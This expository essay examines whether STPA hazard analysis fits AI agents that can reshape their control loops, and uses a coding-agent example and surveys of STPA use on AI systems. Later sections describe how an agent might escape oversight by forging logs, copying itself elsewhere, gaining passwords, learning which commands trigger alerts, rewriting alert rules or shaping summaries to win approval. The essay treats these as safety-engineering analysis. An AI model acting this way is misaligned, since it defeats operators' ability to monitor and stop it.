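# Whether STPA applies to AI agents that can reshape their own control loops

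## How STPA finds hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that safety engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson set out the underlying theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), arguing that engineers were looking for the causes of accidents in too few places. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply the method. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that the aviation, defence and car industries now use it widely.

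In the past few years, researchers have also tried STPA on AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent may be able to acquire new tools or influence the people and programs that supervise it. STPA relies on a diagram of who controls what, and such changes could make it inaccurate. How much this matters depends on how the analyst uses the diagram.

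### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's theory is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its central claim is that safety is a control problem. An accident occurs when nothing keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits, and a broken part is only one way this can happen.

One of Leveson's examples is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave everything as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had already added the catalyst but had only just begun to increase the water flow. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into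 the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, but the design lacked the constraint that the computer must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) traces the effects of each component's failure, while a fault tree starts from the accident and traces back to the failures that could have caused it. Both methods explain accidents by failed components, but no component failed in the reactor.

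Leveson takes her four requirements for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of the process. Most of STPA's vocabulary comes from arranging these in a loop.

| Term | Meaning | Counterpart in a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The part that makes decisions towards a goal and issues control actions | The AI model, together with the program that passes text to it and executes its requests |
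| Controlled process | The part that receives the control actions | The files, databases and services on which the agent works |
| Control action | A command meant to change the process | A typed command, an edit to a file, a call to another program |
| Actuator | The means by which a control action takes effect | Tools, and the permissions that make them work |
| Feedback | Information about the state of the process | Command output, error messages, test results |
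| Sensor | The means of gathering feedback | Read access to files and logs, the program that runs the tests |
| Process model | What the controller believes about the process | The instructions and earlier outputs in the model's working text, and whatever the model infers from them |

One component can be both a controller and a controlled process. A coding agent controls the files it edits, and the person who can switch it off controls the agent.

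The process model deserves the most attention because many accidents begin there. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft brake controller that fails to brake during landing because its process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft has already stopped. The controller draws this conclusion from an accurate reading, since the wheels momentarily stop turning while the anti-skid function operates. In ordinary software, as Leveson notes, the process model may be stored in variables that the program consults, and engineers can list those. They can't do the same for an agent built on a language model, because its process model comes partly from the text in its context and partly from the trained network, and an analyst can easily read only the text.

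### Losses and hazards

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a programming task. The agent runs commands in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that holds a copy of the code and the files the task needs. When it has finished, it submits a change. A human reviewer reads the change and approves merging it into the company's shared codebase. A human operator watches the agent and can stop it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a fuller arrangement of this kind in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructing it from what AI companies have published about their own internal agents.

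The first step of an STPA is to decide what the analysis should prevent. A loss is an outcome that the stakeholders will not accept. It need not involve injury; a failed mission or a leaked secret will do. For the coding agent, two losses are enough to begin with:

- L-1: Outsiders obtain confidential data.
- L-2: The company loses data or services on which it depends.

A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. The difference between the two lies in what engineers can reach. At a nuclear plant they control neither the wind nor the position of the nearest town, but they do control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. Two hazards for the coding agent, each with the losses to which it can lead:

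- H-1: The shared codebase contains code that exposes or destroys data [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: Work on a task reaches data or services outside that task [L-1, L-2].

Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to describe the whole system and leave out causes. "Brake failure" does not qualify, and neither would "the agent is deceptive", which many people who worry about AI might list first. Deception is a possible cause of both hazards, and the analysis considers it later, along with more ordinary causes such as a misread file name. An analyst who starts from one cause is likely to overlook other causes of the same hazard.

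Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. The shared codebase must not contain code that exposes or destroys data, and work on a task must not reach data or services outside that task. A constraint can also cover what must happen if prevention fails. If work does reach outside its task, the system must detect this and halt the work before a loss follows, which is why the operator has the power to stop the agent.

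### The control structure

The second step is the drawing itself, the control structure. Controllers with more authority stand higher on the page. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The coding example has three loops:

- The operator controls the agent. The control action is to stop it, and the feedback is a log of the agent's commands with automatic alerts.
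- The reviewer controls the shared codebase. The control action is to approve a merge, and the feedback consists of the text of the change, the test results and the agent's own summary.
- The agent controls the contents of the sandbox. The control action is to run a command, and the feedback is the output of that command.

Analysts work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibility. The aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. Likewise, the operator has to stop work that has strayed from its task, so the operator needs to know where the agent's commands reach. A log that shows only that the agent is busy is not enough. Drawing the diagram can itself reveal such gaps, for instance a controller that has the authority to act but lacks the information it needs to do so.

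A command arrow, such as "stop", means that the company has built a way to send that command, whether or not the agent obeys it. Leveson and Thomas use the word "control" only for purposeful decisions towards a goal, usually backed by authority and supervision, so not every influence counts as control. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but pilots have no authority over air traffic control. Similarly, the agent's submission prompts the reviewer to start work, but the diagram shows it as information rather than a command. Leveson and Thomas add that confusing commands with feedback rarely does much harm. If an analyst draws a command as feedback, its absence or delay will still come up when the analyst examines the feedback.

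The drawing is deliberately coarse at first, showing functions but not wiring. Analysts usually add actuators and sensors only in the fourth step, when they need to know exactly how a command travels.

### Twelve questions about three control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a given context. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to give the action when it is needed; gives it when it does harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if the action is continuous, stops it too soon or continues it too long. In the third step, the analyst checks every control action in the diagram for all four.

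| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late, out of order | Ended too soon, kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs a command | The agent does not run the tests when its change contains code that erases customer records [H-1] | The agent runs a command that opens a password file when the task does not need it [H-2] | The agent runs a delete command before the switch to a test database has taken effect [H-2] | The agent keeps a program running on a live service after the task has ended [H-2] |
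| Reviewer approves a merge | The reviewer does not approve a repair when the codebase already leaks data [H-1] | The reviewer approves a merge when the change sends customer data to an outside address [H-1] | The reviewer approves a merge before the tests have finished, when the change erases records [H-1] | Not applicable |
| Operator stops the agent | The operator does not stop the agent when its commands reach data outside the task [H-2] | The operator stops the agent when it is halfway through converting a file that other teams use [H-3] | The operator stops the agent too late, after its commands have copied customer records out of the sandbox [H-2] | Not applicable |

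A complete entry has five parts: who acts, which of the four ways applies, the control action, the context, and the hazard. The context matters most because it specifies when the action is unsafe, and no engineer would build in a command that is always unsafe. It has to describe the actual conditions, as in "The reviewer approves a merge when the change sends customer data to an outside address." It would be wrong to write "The reviewer approves a merge in the mistaken belief that the change is harmless," because the belief is a cause, and analysts don't identify causes until the fourth step.

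The entry about stopping the agent halfway through a file conversion did not fit either of the original hazards. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a sign that a hazard may be missing from the list. The missing hazard here was H-3: a file the company depends on is incomplete [L-2]. The steps are listed in order, but analysts go back and forth between them.

Two cells are marked "not applicable" because an approval and a stop command have no duration. The handbook treats a power-off switch the same way. Restarting the agent too soon would be a fault in the "resume" command, which a more complete diagram would include.

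A good sandbox would make several of these entries impossible. They stay in the table because STPA is a worst-case analysis, and the sandbox may not work or may not cover the case at hand. The company would also want the agent to leave password files alone even if the sandbox blocked access to them.

The row for the agent's commands is the least satisfactory. A brake command has an amount and perhaps a direction, and analysts following the handbook check whether the amount is too much or too little and whether the direction is wrong. But a typed command can be almost any text, so this one row stands for thousands of different actions. A serious analysis would split it into reading, deleting, sending data out, installing software and so on. The table can also miss hazards that arise in contexts nobody thought of.

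Timing matters especially for AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as potentially the hardest to overcome, because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds. Carlucci and colleagues highlight a case similar to the late stop in the table, in which an oversight team shuts down an AI system only after harmful output has appeared.

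### From a late stop to a safety constraint

In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could come about by writing loss scenarios, which trace the causes from some circumstance in the loop to the hazard. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts these scenarios into four classes by where in the loop things go wrong. He illustrates them with the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed because its software shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

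The controller may have made the wrong decision despite correct feedback, shutting off the engines when the touchdown signal indicated that the craft was in the air. The feedback may have been wrong, indicating a landing while the craft was still in the air. The action may have changed on its way, so that the lander received a shut-off command the controller never sent. Or the process may have behaved unexpectedly, with the engines shutting off without any command. In fact, the feedback was wrong. The landing legs shook as they unfolded, and the very sensitive touchdown sensors responded to the shaking. The sensors worked as specified, so a search for a broken one would have found nothing.

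For the late stop, the four classes give four different stories:

- Wrong decision on correct feedback. An alert shows promptly that the agent is copying customer records. Company rules require the operator to get a manager's permission first, and the stop comes ten minutes later.
- Bad feedback. The agent is copying records, but the log entries wait in a queue, and the operator sees them only after the copy is complete.
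- Action not carried out as given. The operator presses the button in time, but the command waits behind other messages on its way to the sandbox.
- Process not responding as expected. The command arrives in time and ends the agent's main program, but a background program that the agent had started goes on copying.

Carlucci and colleagues include versions of the first two in their own scenarios for a late shutdown. Nothing has broken in either scenario: in one, an organisation's decision procedure is too slow, and in the other, a signal exists at the source but reaches the controller late or not at all.

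Executing a command late can be fatal. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical lock so that the bomb bay door could not close while he was in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit gave the command to close it. When the worker released the lock several hours later, the old command took effect and the door killed him.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes a similar gap between command and effect, in which a program resets an untrusted agent's memory without clearing it. The paper classifies this as an unsafe control action. In Thomas's classification it would be a loss scenario, because the reset command was correct but had no effect. The difference matters little as long as the analysis includes the case somewhere.

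The four classes apply equally well when the agent is the controller. An agent might run a delete command before the switch to a test database has taken effect. If the switch command failed without an error message, the agent's process model would show that the switch succeeded, and the deletion would go to the live database. According to the handbook, a common flaw is that the controller assumes its earlier command worked, especially when no feedback could show otherwise. To cover security as well, the analyst asks at each point how an adversary could cause the same failure, for example by forging the output that the agent reads.

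It is tempting to shorten all this to a list of factors such as "slow log" and "inattentive operator". Leveson and Thomas call that the most common mistake of the fourth step, because single factors out of context amount to an FMEA again, and nobody sees how they combine. For the late stop the combination is what counts. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, offers a template for constraints on timing: the controller shall provide the command within a set number of seconds of a given event. The operator must therefore stop the agent within so many seconds of the first command that reaches outside the task. To find the number, add up the delays around the loop and compare them with the time the agent needs to do harm:

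T(feedback) + T(decision) + T(command) + T(response) < T(harm)

Each term on the left corresponds to one of the four scenarios. Suppose the log refreshes once a minute, the operator needs 30 seconds to decide, and the command and the agent's shutdown take five seconds each. The total is 100 seconds. If the agent can copy the customer records in ten seconds, no amount of operator training will satisfy the constraint, because the shutdown would come a minute too late even if the operator decided instantly.

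The analyst then has to look for a constraint on another part of the system. One candidate is that the sandbox must hold every transfer to an outside address for longer than the operator's whole loop takes, here 100 seconds. This lengthens the time to harm instead of shortening the delays. The background program that survives the stop needs a separate constraint because the last delay has no upper limit for that program. The stop command must therefore end every program that the agent has started. Both constraints trace back to the late stop, then to work that reaches data outside its task, and finally to the loss of confidential data, so an engineer who later questions the 100-second wait can look up its purpose.

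## What STPA takes as given and what it can claim to cover

The 100-second hold on outgoing transfers protects the customer records only if every transfer passes through the sandbox. If the coding agent found another way out, the hold would still work as designed but would not protect the records. This suggests an objection to using STPA on AI agents at all, because the method assumes a fixed control structure and a capable agent may change its own. The strength of the objection depends on what "fixed" means.

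### Three meanings of "fixed"

It could mean that the real system never changes, that the analysts keep their diagram of it fixed during the analysis, or that they know in advance every structure the system might have.

STPA can be applied to systems that change. In the paper that introduced STAMP, Leveson describes a system as "not a static design" but a process that keeps adapting to changes in itself and its surroundings. STPA's fourth step therefore covers sensors and actuators that wear out and decision rules that become inadequate over time. An analysis can also cover a change in who is in control, if somebody has drawn that change in the control structure. For example, an aircraft's wheel brakes may have an alternate mode that bypasses the automatic brake controller. In one of Leveson and Thomas's loss scenarios, the controller commands braking after a switch to that mode, but the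 command has no effect.

The control structure diagram needs to stay fixed only while analysts work through it. STPA's third step takes the control actions one at a time, so a control action that turns up partway through needs its own row in the table. Leveson and Thomas let analysts start with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and redraw the diagram as the design develops. Each version of the table then applies to one version of the diagram.

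Analysts can carry out an STPA without knowing every structure the system could take. They would need to know them all only if they wanted one analysis to cover the whole working life of a system that can rearrange itself. Relying on an analysis requires only that the system in operation match the control structure the analysts drew, or that someone find out it no longer does soon enough to act. This condition is easy to forget with a brake controller, which does not rewire itself, but meeting it may be the hardest part of applying STPA to an AI agent.

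### Drift, and how engineers watch for it

Many of Leveson's examples are systems that changed after they were designed. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers under pressure to cut costs had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. No single decision made the plant dangerous. Leveson follows the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in treating this drift as a search for cheaper ways of working, which pushes an organisation towards the limits of safe practice. She argues that engineers should be able to predict the drift, and perhaps control it, because the search has a direction.

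Sometimes one part of a system changes and the rest is not adjusted to match. The designers of early pacemakers assumed the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. When doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, the old hazard analysis no longer applied.

Leveson and Thomas turn this lesson into a routine. Engineers write down the assumptions behind an analysis and then watch them, treating a failing assumption as a leading indicator, a warning before an accident. Their main example is TCAS, the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. Its designers assumed that commercial aircraft fly no faster than 600 knots, so they allowed for two aircraft closing at up to 1,200. They also assumed that, for 20 years, there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. For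 each assumption, engineers record how and when to check it and what to do if it fails. They make some checks only after a "signpost", an event such as a reduction in the required distance between aircraft.

This only helps if somebody acts on the warning. Leveson describes a chemical company that judged a catalyst to be inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, and two explosions followed at the company's plants. The company's engineers still treated the catalyst as inert when they designed another plant, which also had a serious accident.

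The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 comes closest to the problem that AI agents raise. The safety of TCAS depended on two air traffic controllers being on duty, on pilots following TCAS when it contradicted air traffic control, and on airlines training them to do so. But the Swiss control centre had been leaving only one controller working at night for a while, and the airline had gone a long time without training its pilots to follow TCAS in such conflicts. On the night of the collision, maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible conflict alert without his knowing. The second controller's absence and the loss of the alert changed the control structure itself by removing a controller and a feedback channel.

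So Leveson's framework allows for a structure that changes. In her accounts, managers, doctors, airlines and maintenance crews make the changes, and most take months or years, which is slow enough for audits and surveys. The disabled alert was a faster change, and nobody caught it in time. An AI agent that comes across a password can add a control action in seconds. As with the late stop, the interval between checks plus the time to respond must be shorter than the time from the change to the harm, so a quarterly audit can't be relied on to prevent harm that occurs ten seconds after a change.

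The people in these accounts were trying to save money or get their work done, not to escape control. With AI, the changes may be deliberate. The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which borrows its title from Leveson's book on STAMP, argues that AI can "act back" on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it, and that this may turn a safety problem into a security problem. An agent could deceive the company that runs the system by forging logs, or evade the usual monitoring by copying itself elsewhere. The handbook's security questions cover forged feedback, but a programme of leading indicators assumes that the checks themselves remain trustworthy.

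### What the tables can cover

Leveson and Thomas call the four ways in which a control action can be unsafe "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the fault must lie in giving that command at all (which includes giving too much of it, or in the wrong direction), in its timing, or in its duration.

This proves less than it might seem to. It guarantees that every unsafe use of a listed control action has a column in the table, but the analysts still have to fill the cell, and for that they need contexts. Suppose the drawing has *n* control actions and the analysts describe the context by *k* yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the tests have finished or whether the change touches customer data. The number of combinations to check is at most

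4 × *n* × 2^*k*

For the three control actions of the coding example and ten conditions, that makes 12,288 combinations, which an analyst with a computer could go through in full. So if analysts first list the control actions and conditions, they can enumerate every unsafe control action that can be expressed with those lists.

Loss scenarios cannot be enumerated this way. Thomas's four classes show where in the loop to look, but each class has no limit on possible causes. Leveson and Thomas end several of their lists with "other problems" or "etc."

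Nothing in the method shows that the drawing is complete. Leveson says that no process model inside a controller is complete "in the absolute sense", and that the aim is to make these models complete enough to keep the safety constraints. The same must hold for the analyst's model of the whole system. The handbook's review questions do find some omissions, such as a physical process with no controller or a controller without the feedback that its responsibilities require. But they are much better at finding required elements that are missing than unwanted ones that are present. If the coding agent holds a forgotten password to the shared codebase, the drawing still shows the reviewer with a control action and feedback, and nothing in it looks wrong.

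The fourth step gives the analyst another chance to find what is missing from the control structure diagram. One of Thomas's classes covers a process that changes without any command from its controller, so the analyst should ask how the shared codebase could change when the reviewer has approved nothing. That question might well lead to the forgotten password, but the analyst might also think of a disk fault and stop there. Whether the analyst finds the missing part depends on imagination and knowledge of the system, and the proof about the four columns does not guarantee it.

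### How STPA compares with other methods

Leveson and Thomas claim from experience that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost, but the published evidence is more mixed.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups looked for software safety requirements in a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and TCAS. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method.

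| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 |

STPA produced the most requirements and took the longest. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement or, more plausibly, the total counts duplicates. The column therefore measures how many requirements each method produced, but it doesn't show whether STPA found everything the others did.

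The types of requirement are more informative. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types such as missing input, wrong output and missing feedback. On average, the STPA groups covered 70% of the types found by the three methods combined, and only FMEA or fault trees found the remaining 30%. In this experiment, STPA missed some of what the older methods found, and it took longer. But the analysts were beginners, and the experiment yielded only nine group reports. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner limit their finding about the extra time to analysts with little or no experience.

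*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods gave similar results, with hardly any advantage either way. The study looked at a car's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. It compared a new FMEA with the STPA from an earlier study by Sulaman, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, which had identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in its first step. One possible reason for the similar results is that the FMEA covered some of the same problems as STPA, because it included software behaving wrongly, for example by activating the brakes when it should not, as well as broken parts.

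Other evidence favours STPA but is hard to generalise. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier comparison in which Leveson and colleagues repeated the wheel brake example from ARP 4761, a set of recommended safety practices for aircraft. STPA identified hazards that the ARP process had left out, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. In the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), the safety engineer Matthew Squair pointed out that STPA had been compared with the standard's own worked example. Another participant replied that reworking such an example is a normal way to compare methods, but warned against generalising too far. A worked example is meant to teach the procedure, and a team certifying a real aircraft would presumably do a more thorough analysis. Teikari, reviewing methods for nuclear control systems in 2014, reported that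 STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed.

An analyst who repeats an STPA analysis may not get the same results. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) measured how consistent STPA and two other systems-based methods were when the same people repeated an analysis, and how well their results agreed with a reference standard. STPA identified the most risks, but its scores on both tests were only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly.

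The closest evidence on how much different analysts disagree concerns CAST, a method that applies STAMP to past accidents. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton reported 360 comparisons of analyses by 30 experts. CAST users agreed with each other significantly more than users of two rival methods did, but the correlations for all three methods were again weak to moderate. Explaining a known accident is a different task from predicting one, so the result applies only loosely to STPA. But if a repeated analysis gives a noticeably different list of risks, neither list is likely to be exhaustive, whatever the columns guarantee in principle. For that reason, more than one team should analyze an important system.

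With train doors, brakes and collision warnings, someone could also give the analysts a reasonably accurate description of the system before they started. Experiments of this kind can show how well people search a given structure, but not how well they anticipate a structure that the system will acquire later.

### Harel's criticism

Avi Harel of Ergolight argues in *STPD* (2026) that STPA relies on engineers to identify most hazardous scenarios at design time, and that it deals with fixed control loops while modern systems keep changing in operation. He adds that the number of possible system states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so exhaustive analysis is infeasible.

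The complaint about scale is arithmetically correct, since the three control actions of the coding example would give over 12 million combinations with 20 yes-or-no conditions instead of ten. But Leveson and Thomas never ask analysts to work at that level of detail. They manage complexity by abstraction, grouping two or three pilots into one "flight crew" and dozens of buttons and levers into one "climb manoeuvre", which analysts split up later where it matters. Grouping also reduces the number of conditions, and each condition removed halves the number of combinations.

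However, abstraction has a bigger drawback for AI agents than for aircraft. A single arrow marked "runs a command" keeps the drawing small but hides most of what could change. The agent could install a program that sends email, and the arrow would look the same.

Harel has a point about practice on fixed loops, but one of his main examples does not support it. Near Kandahar in 2001, a battery change reset a GPS unit that was supplying the position of a Taliban target. The unit returned to its navigation mode and gave its own position instead. The design was terrible, but the loop was the same before and after the reset. The user's process model was wrong because the feedback did not make the new mode clear, and analysts look for that kind of scenario in an ordinary STPA.

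Harel's remedy, system-theoretic process design (STPD), has engineers define a limited set of operating scenarios in advance. While the system runs, its components refer to a shared record of the current scenario. If they disagree, or if the situation fits no scenario, the system falls back to a restricted safe mode. This fallback is useful because nobody has to predict the particular surprise, but engineers still have to foresee the scenarios at design time. Harel acknowledges that the approach needs formal development and empirical validation, and that it does not solve defective sensors or cyberattacks. An agent could presumably defeat STPD by tampering with the shared record.

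### What counts as a structural change

A structural change adds or removes a controller, control action or feedback channel, rather than changing how someone uses the existing ones. If the coding agent deletes the wrong file in its sandbox, the result may be disastrous, but the structure is intact because running commands there was already one of its control actions. The structure does change if the agent obtains a password that lets it merge code without the reviewer, because the drawing allowed only the reviewer to merge code.

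Whether a change counts as structural depends on how detailed the drawing is, as the email program shows. In a drawing where the agent just "runs commands", almost nothing it does would count. A workable test is whether the agent can now affect or observe a person, program or process to which the drawing gives it no path. If it can, the change is structural, even if the agent got there by typing an ordinary command. The analysts then have to add an arrow and repeat at least part of the analysis. Researchers have also proposed an extension of STPA for systems that adapt themselves.

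An agent could change its control structure in three ways that matter for safety:

- **New actuators.** The agent gains a means of acting on something, such as a password, a software tool or a second agent that it can direct. The table of unsafe control actions has no row for what it can now do.
- **New sensors.** The agent gains a source of information, such as read access to the log that the operator watches. Reading a log alters nothing by itself, so this is easy to dismiss as harmless. But it could improve the agent's process model of its own supervision, for instance by showing which commands trigger an alert.
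- **Influence over controllers.** The agent affects the decisions of the people or programs that control it. If it can rewrite the rules that trigger alerts, it has a control action over its own monitor, and the change is plainly structural. Persuading the reviewer is harder to classify because the agent's summary is already in the drawing as information. An agent that wrote its summaries to win approval, and adjusted them according to which ones succeeded, would have a goal and feedback but no authority, so it would fit the handbook's notion of control only in part. The analyst would have to decide whether to draw that influence as a control action, and the reviewer might have no idea that it existed.

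## Published uses of STPA on machine learning and AI systems

Researchers have mostly applied STPA to AI systems that could do none of these things. Those systems estimated a patient's risk, generated images or operated a brake, and engineers decided what each system could access. Researchers began applying STPA to agents only recently. The studies are easiest to compare when ordered by how much the AI could do without a person.

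### AI that informs or assists a person

Many AI systems only produce information, and somebody else acts on it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such a system still belongs in the analysis as a controller and should meet Ashby's four requirements. Dobbe's example is the Dutch government's use of statistical risk profiles to look for welfare fraud. The profiles used illegitimate inputs, nothing in the system modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, and no safeguard caught the errors.

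*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) contains the fullest set of case studies. Rismani and colleagues analysed a sepsis warning system, an image generator and an automatic insulin pump, drawing three diagrams for each to cover its development as well as its use. They then used this experience to write PHASE, a guideline for applying STPA to AI.

| System | Process in the diagram | Main controllers | Unsafe control actions |
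|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Collecting and processing data | Data teams, hospital database manager | 9 |
| Sepsis warning | Building the model | Data scientist | 12 |
| Sepsis warning | Clinical use | Physician, and the warning system if its use is compulsory | 12 |
| Image generator | Filtering the training data | Responsible-AI team, product team, data filter | 22 |
| Image generator | Combining the model with its safety filters | The same two teams, two filters, the image model | 16 |
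| Image generator | Making a video for a client | Client, filmmaker, viewer, the image generator | 9 |
| Insulin pump | Automatic dosing | Learning agent, pump, glucose monitor | 17 |
| Insulin pump | Designing the agent | Developer | No count given |
| Insulin pump | Patient care | Physician, caregiver, the whole device | No count given |

The counts are a poor guide to danger. The analyses of data filtering and insulin dosing each examined four control actions, and the count was 22 for data filtering and 17 for insulin dosing, even though a wrong dose of insulin can kill someone, which a badly filtered set of pictures usually can't. A count depends on how finely the analyst divides the contexts. The column of controllers is more informative because it shows that people hold most of the control in most of the nine diagrams.

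The sepsis system has the least freedom of the three because it can only raise an alarm. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict which premature infants will develop a dangerous infection before their doctors suspect one. A Dutch hospital was running it in the background for research, and doctors were not yet acting on its predictions.

Even so, Rismani and colleagues needed two diagrams for its clinical use. If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, the doctor is at the top with two control actions, ordering a blood test and prescribing treatment, and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to use the system, the system moves above the doctor and the alarm becomes a third control action. That action can then be unsafe in the usual ways: the alarm may be missing, false or late, or so frequent that doctors start to ignore it.

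The software is identical in both diagrams, but a hospital rule has given it a control action, so the change is structural. This fits Leveson and Thomas's view that control usually involves authority. An administrator has to issue such a rule, so an analyst can find out about it. Rismani and colleagues add that the hierarchy may also shift with patterns of use, which is harder to spot. For example, a tired doctor who follows every alarm gives the system much the same authority without any written record.

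The case also shows that an analysis of the model alone would miss some causes of hazards. Even if an audit found the model accurate enough, a clinician could still misdiagnose the patient, which is one of the hazards, by trusting an imperfect alarm too much or misunderstanding it.

For the image generator, which responds to users' requests, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, including artists who use such tools. Their values led to an unusual list of losses, including creativity, diversity and reputation. In the second diagram, the image model sits between a filter for the user's request and a filter for the finished picture. People take many of the unsafe control actions. For example, the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late because it has too many reviews to do, and the product team launches with thresholds meant for another product.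 The analysis did not cover how the developers obtained their source data.

Rismani and colleagues checked their lists of hazards against the literature and with experts, and tried the guideline on students. They did not measure whether STPA worked better than another method on these systems, or whether the listed hazards later occurred. Their work is good evidence that analysts can carry out an STPA on such systems, but weaker evidence that the analysts will find the hazards that matter.

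### Brakes and aircraft

A learned controller in a vehicle has more freedom, because it acts before anyone can approve the action. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers on such systems. According to its table, 11 concern autonomous road vehicles. The others cover ships, drones, cranes, factory robots that work beside people, teams of mobile robots, and a few stationary systems, such as a smart television. Fourteen papers used STPA unmodified, and the other 17 adapted it or combined it with something else.

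Only two of the 31 also modelled the development process. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because the root cause of a learned component's failure may lie in its training data or design, and watching the system in operation may not reveal it. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for data preparation, model training, model evaluation and the layers inside the neural network.

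A case study of DeepSTPA examined an automatic emergency brake controlled by a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. In the ordinary diagram, this agent has one relevant control action, the signal to the brakes, and the obvious unsafe control action is failing to send the correct signal. The development loops added developers' mistakes, such as leaving a goal out of the reward or choosing the wrong training settings. The loops inside the network added problems such as a layer extracting too little information from its input.

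The loops for development are useful, but they don't need a new method. Rismani and colleagues put developers into their diagrams and followed the handbook's four steps. The loops for layers are more doubtful. A layer that extracts too little information is a cause of a wrong brake signal, so under the handbook's rules it belongs among the loss scenarios. Qi and colleagues support their extension by rating ordinary STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively", though they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. It is hard to judge from these ratings how many important hazards the extra work would find.

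*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) took another approach, in which a neural network controls an aircraft and a separate run-time assurance system keeps its behaviour within limits. The study used STPA to derive safety requirements for this arrangement, with a view to flight tests on a full-scale aircraft. It left larger formations and a wider range of flying conditions to later work. The approach is attractive because engineers needn't know everything the network has learned. They do need every relevant command to pass through the assurance system, as with the 100-second hold in the coding example, and an aircraft's network has no obvious way to bypass that system.

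Work on vehicles and learned controllers has continued. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that the steps of STPA fit components that engineers designed, but that analysts must reinterpret them for a trained neural network because its behaviour emerges from learning. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines STPA with HARA, the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment, and again uses a simple control structure with an autonomous driver.

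### Insulin without a human in the loop

In the third system in *From Silos to Systems*, the AI makes a medical decision that no person reviews. Some people with diabetes already wear an artificial pancreas, a device that measures their glucose and injects insulin automatically. Researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning agent that would tailor the doses to each patient.

The dosing diagram has three automated controllers: the agent, which sets the amount and timing of insulin; the pump, which delivers it; and the glucose monitor, which measures the patient's glucose. The monitor is, strictly speaking, a sensor, but the analysis still covers inaccurate readings. The patient receives insulin and supplies data. None of the four control actions lets a person correct or stop the agent.

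Rismani and colleagues began with two hazards, a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small. They found 17 unsafe control actions, such as the agent delaying an injection or the pump failing to deliver one. Seven loss scenarios explain them:

- the developers designed or trained the agent badly
- they specified the wrong reward
- a faulty monitor gives the agent wrong readings
- the monitor is physically broken
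- the monitor takes readings too often or too rarely
- the pump or its tubes are damaged
- the pump's own controller is out of tune with the agent's instructions

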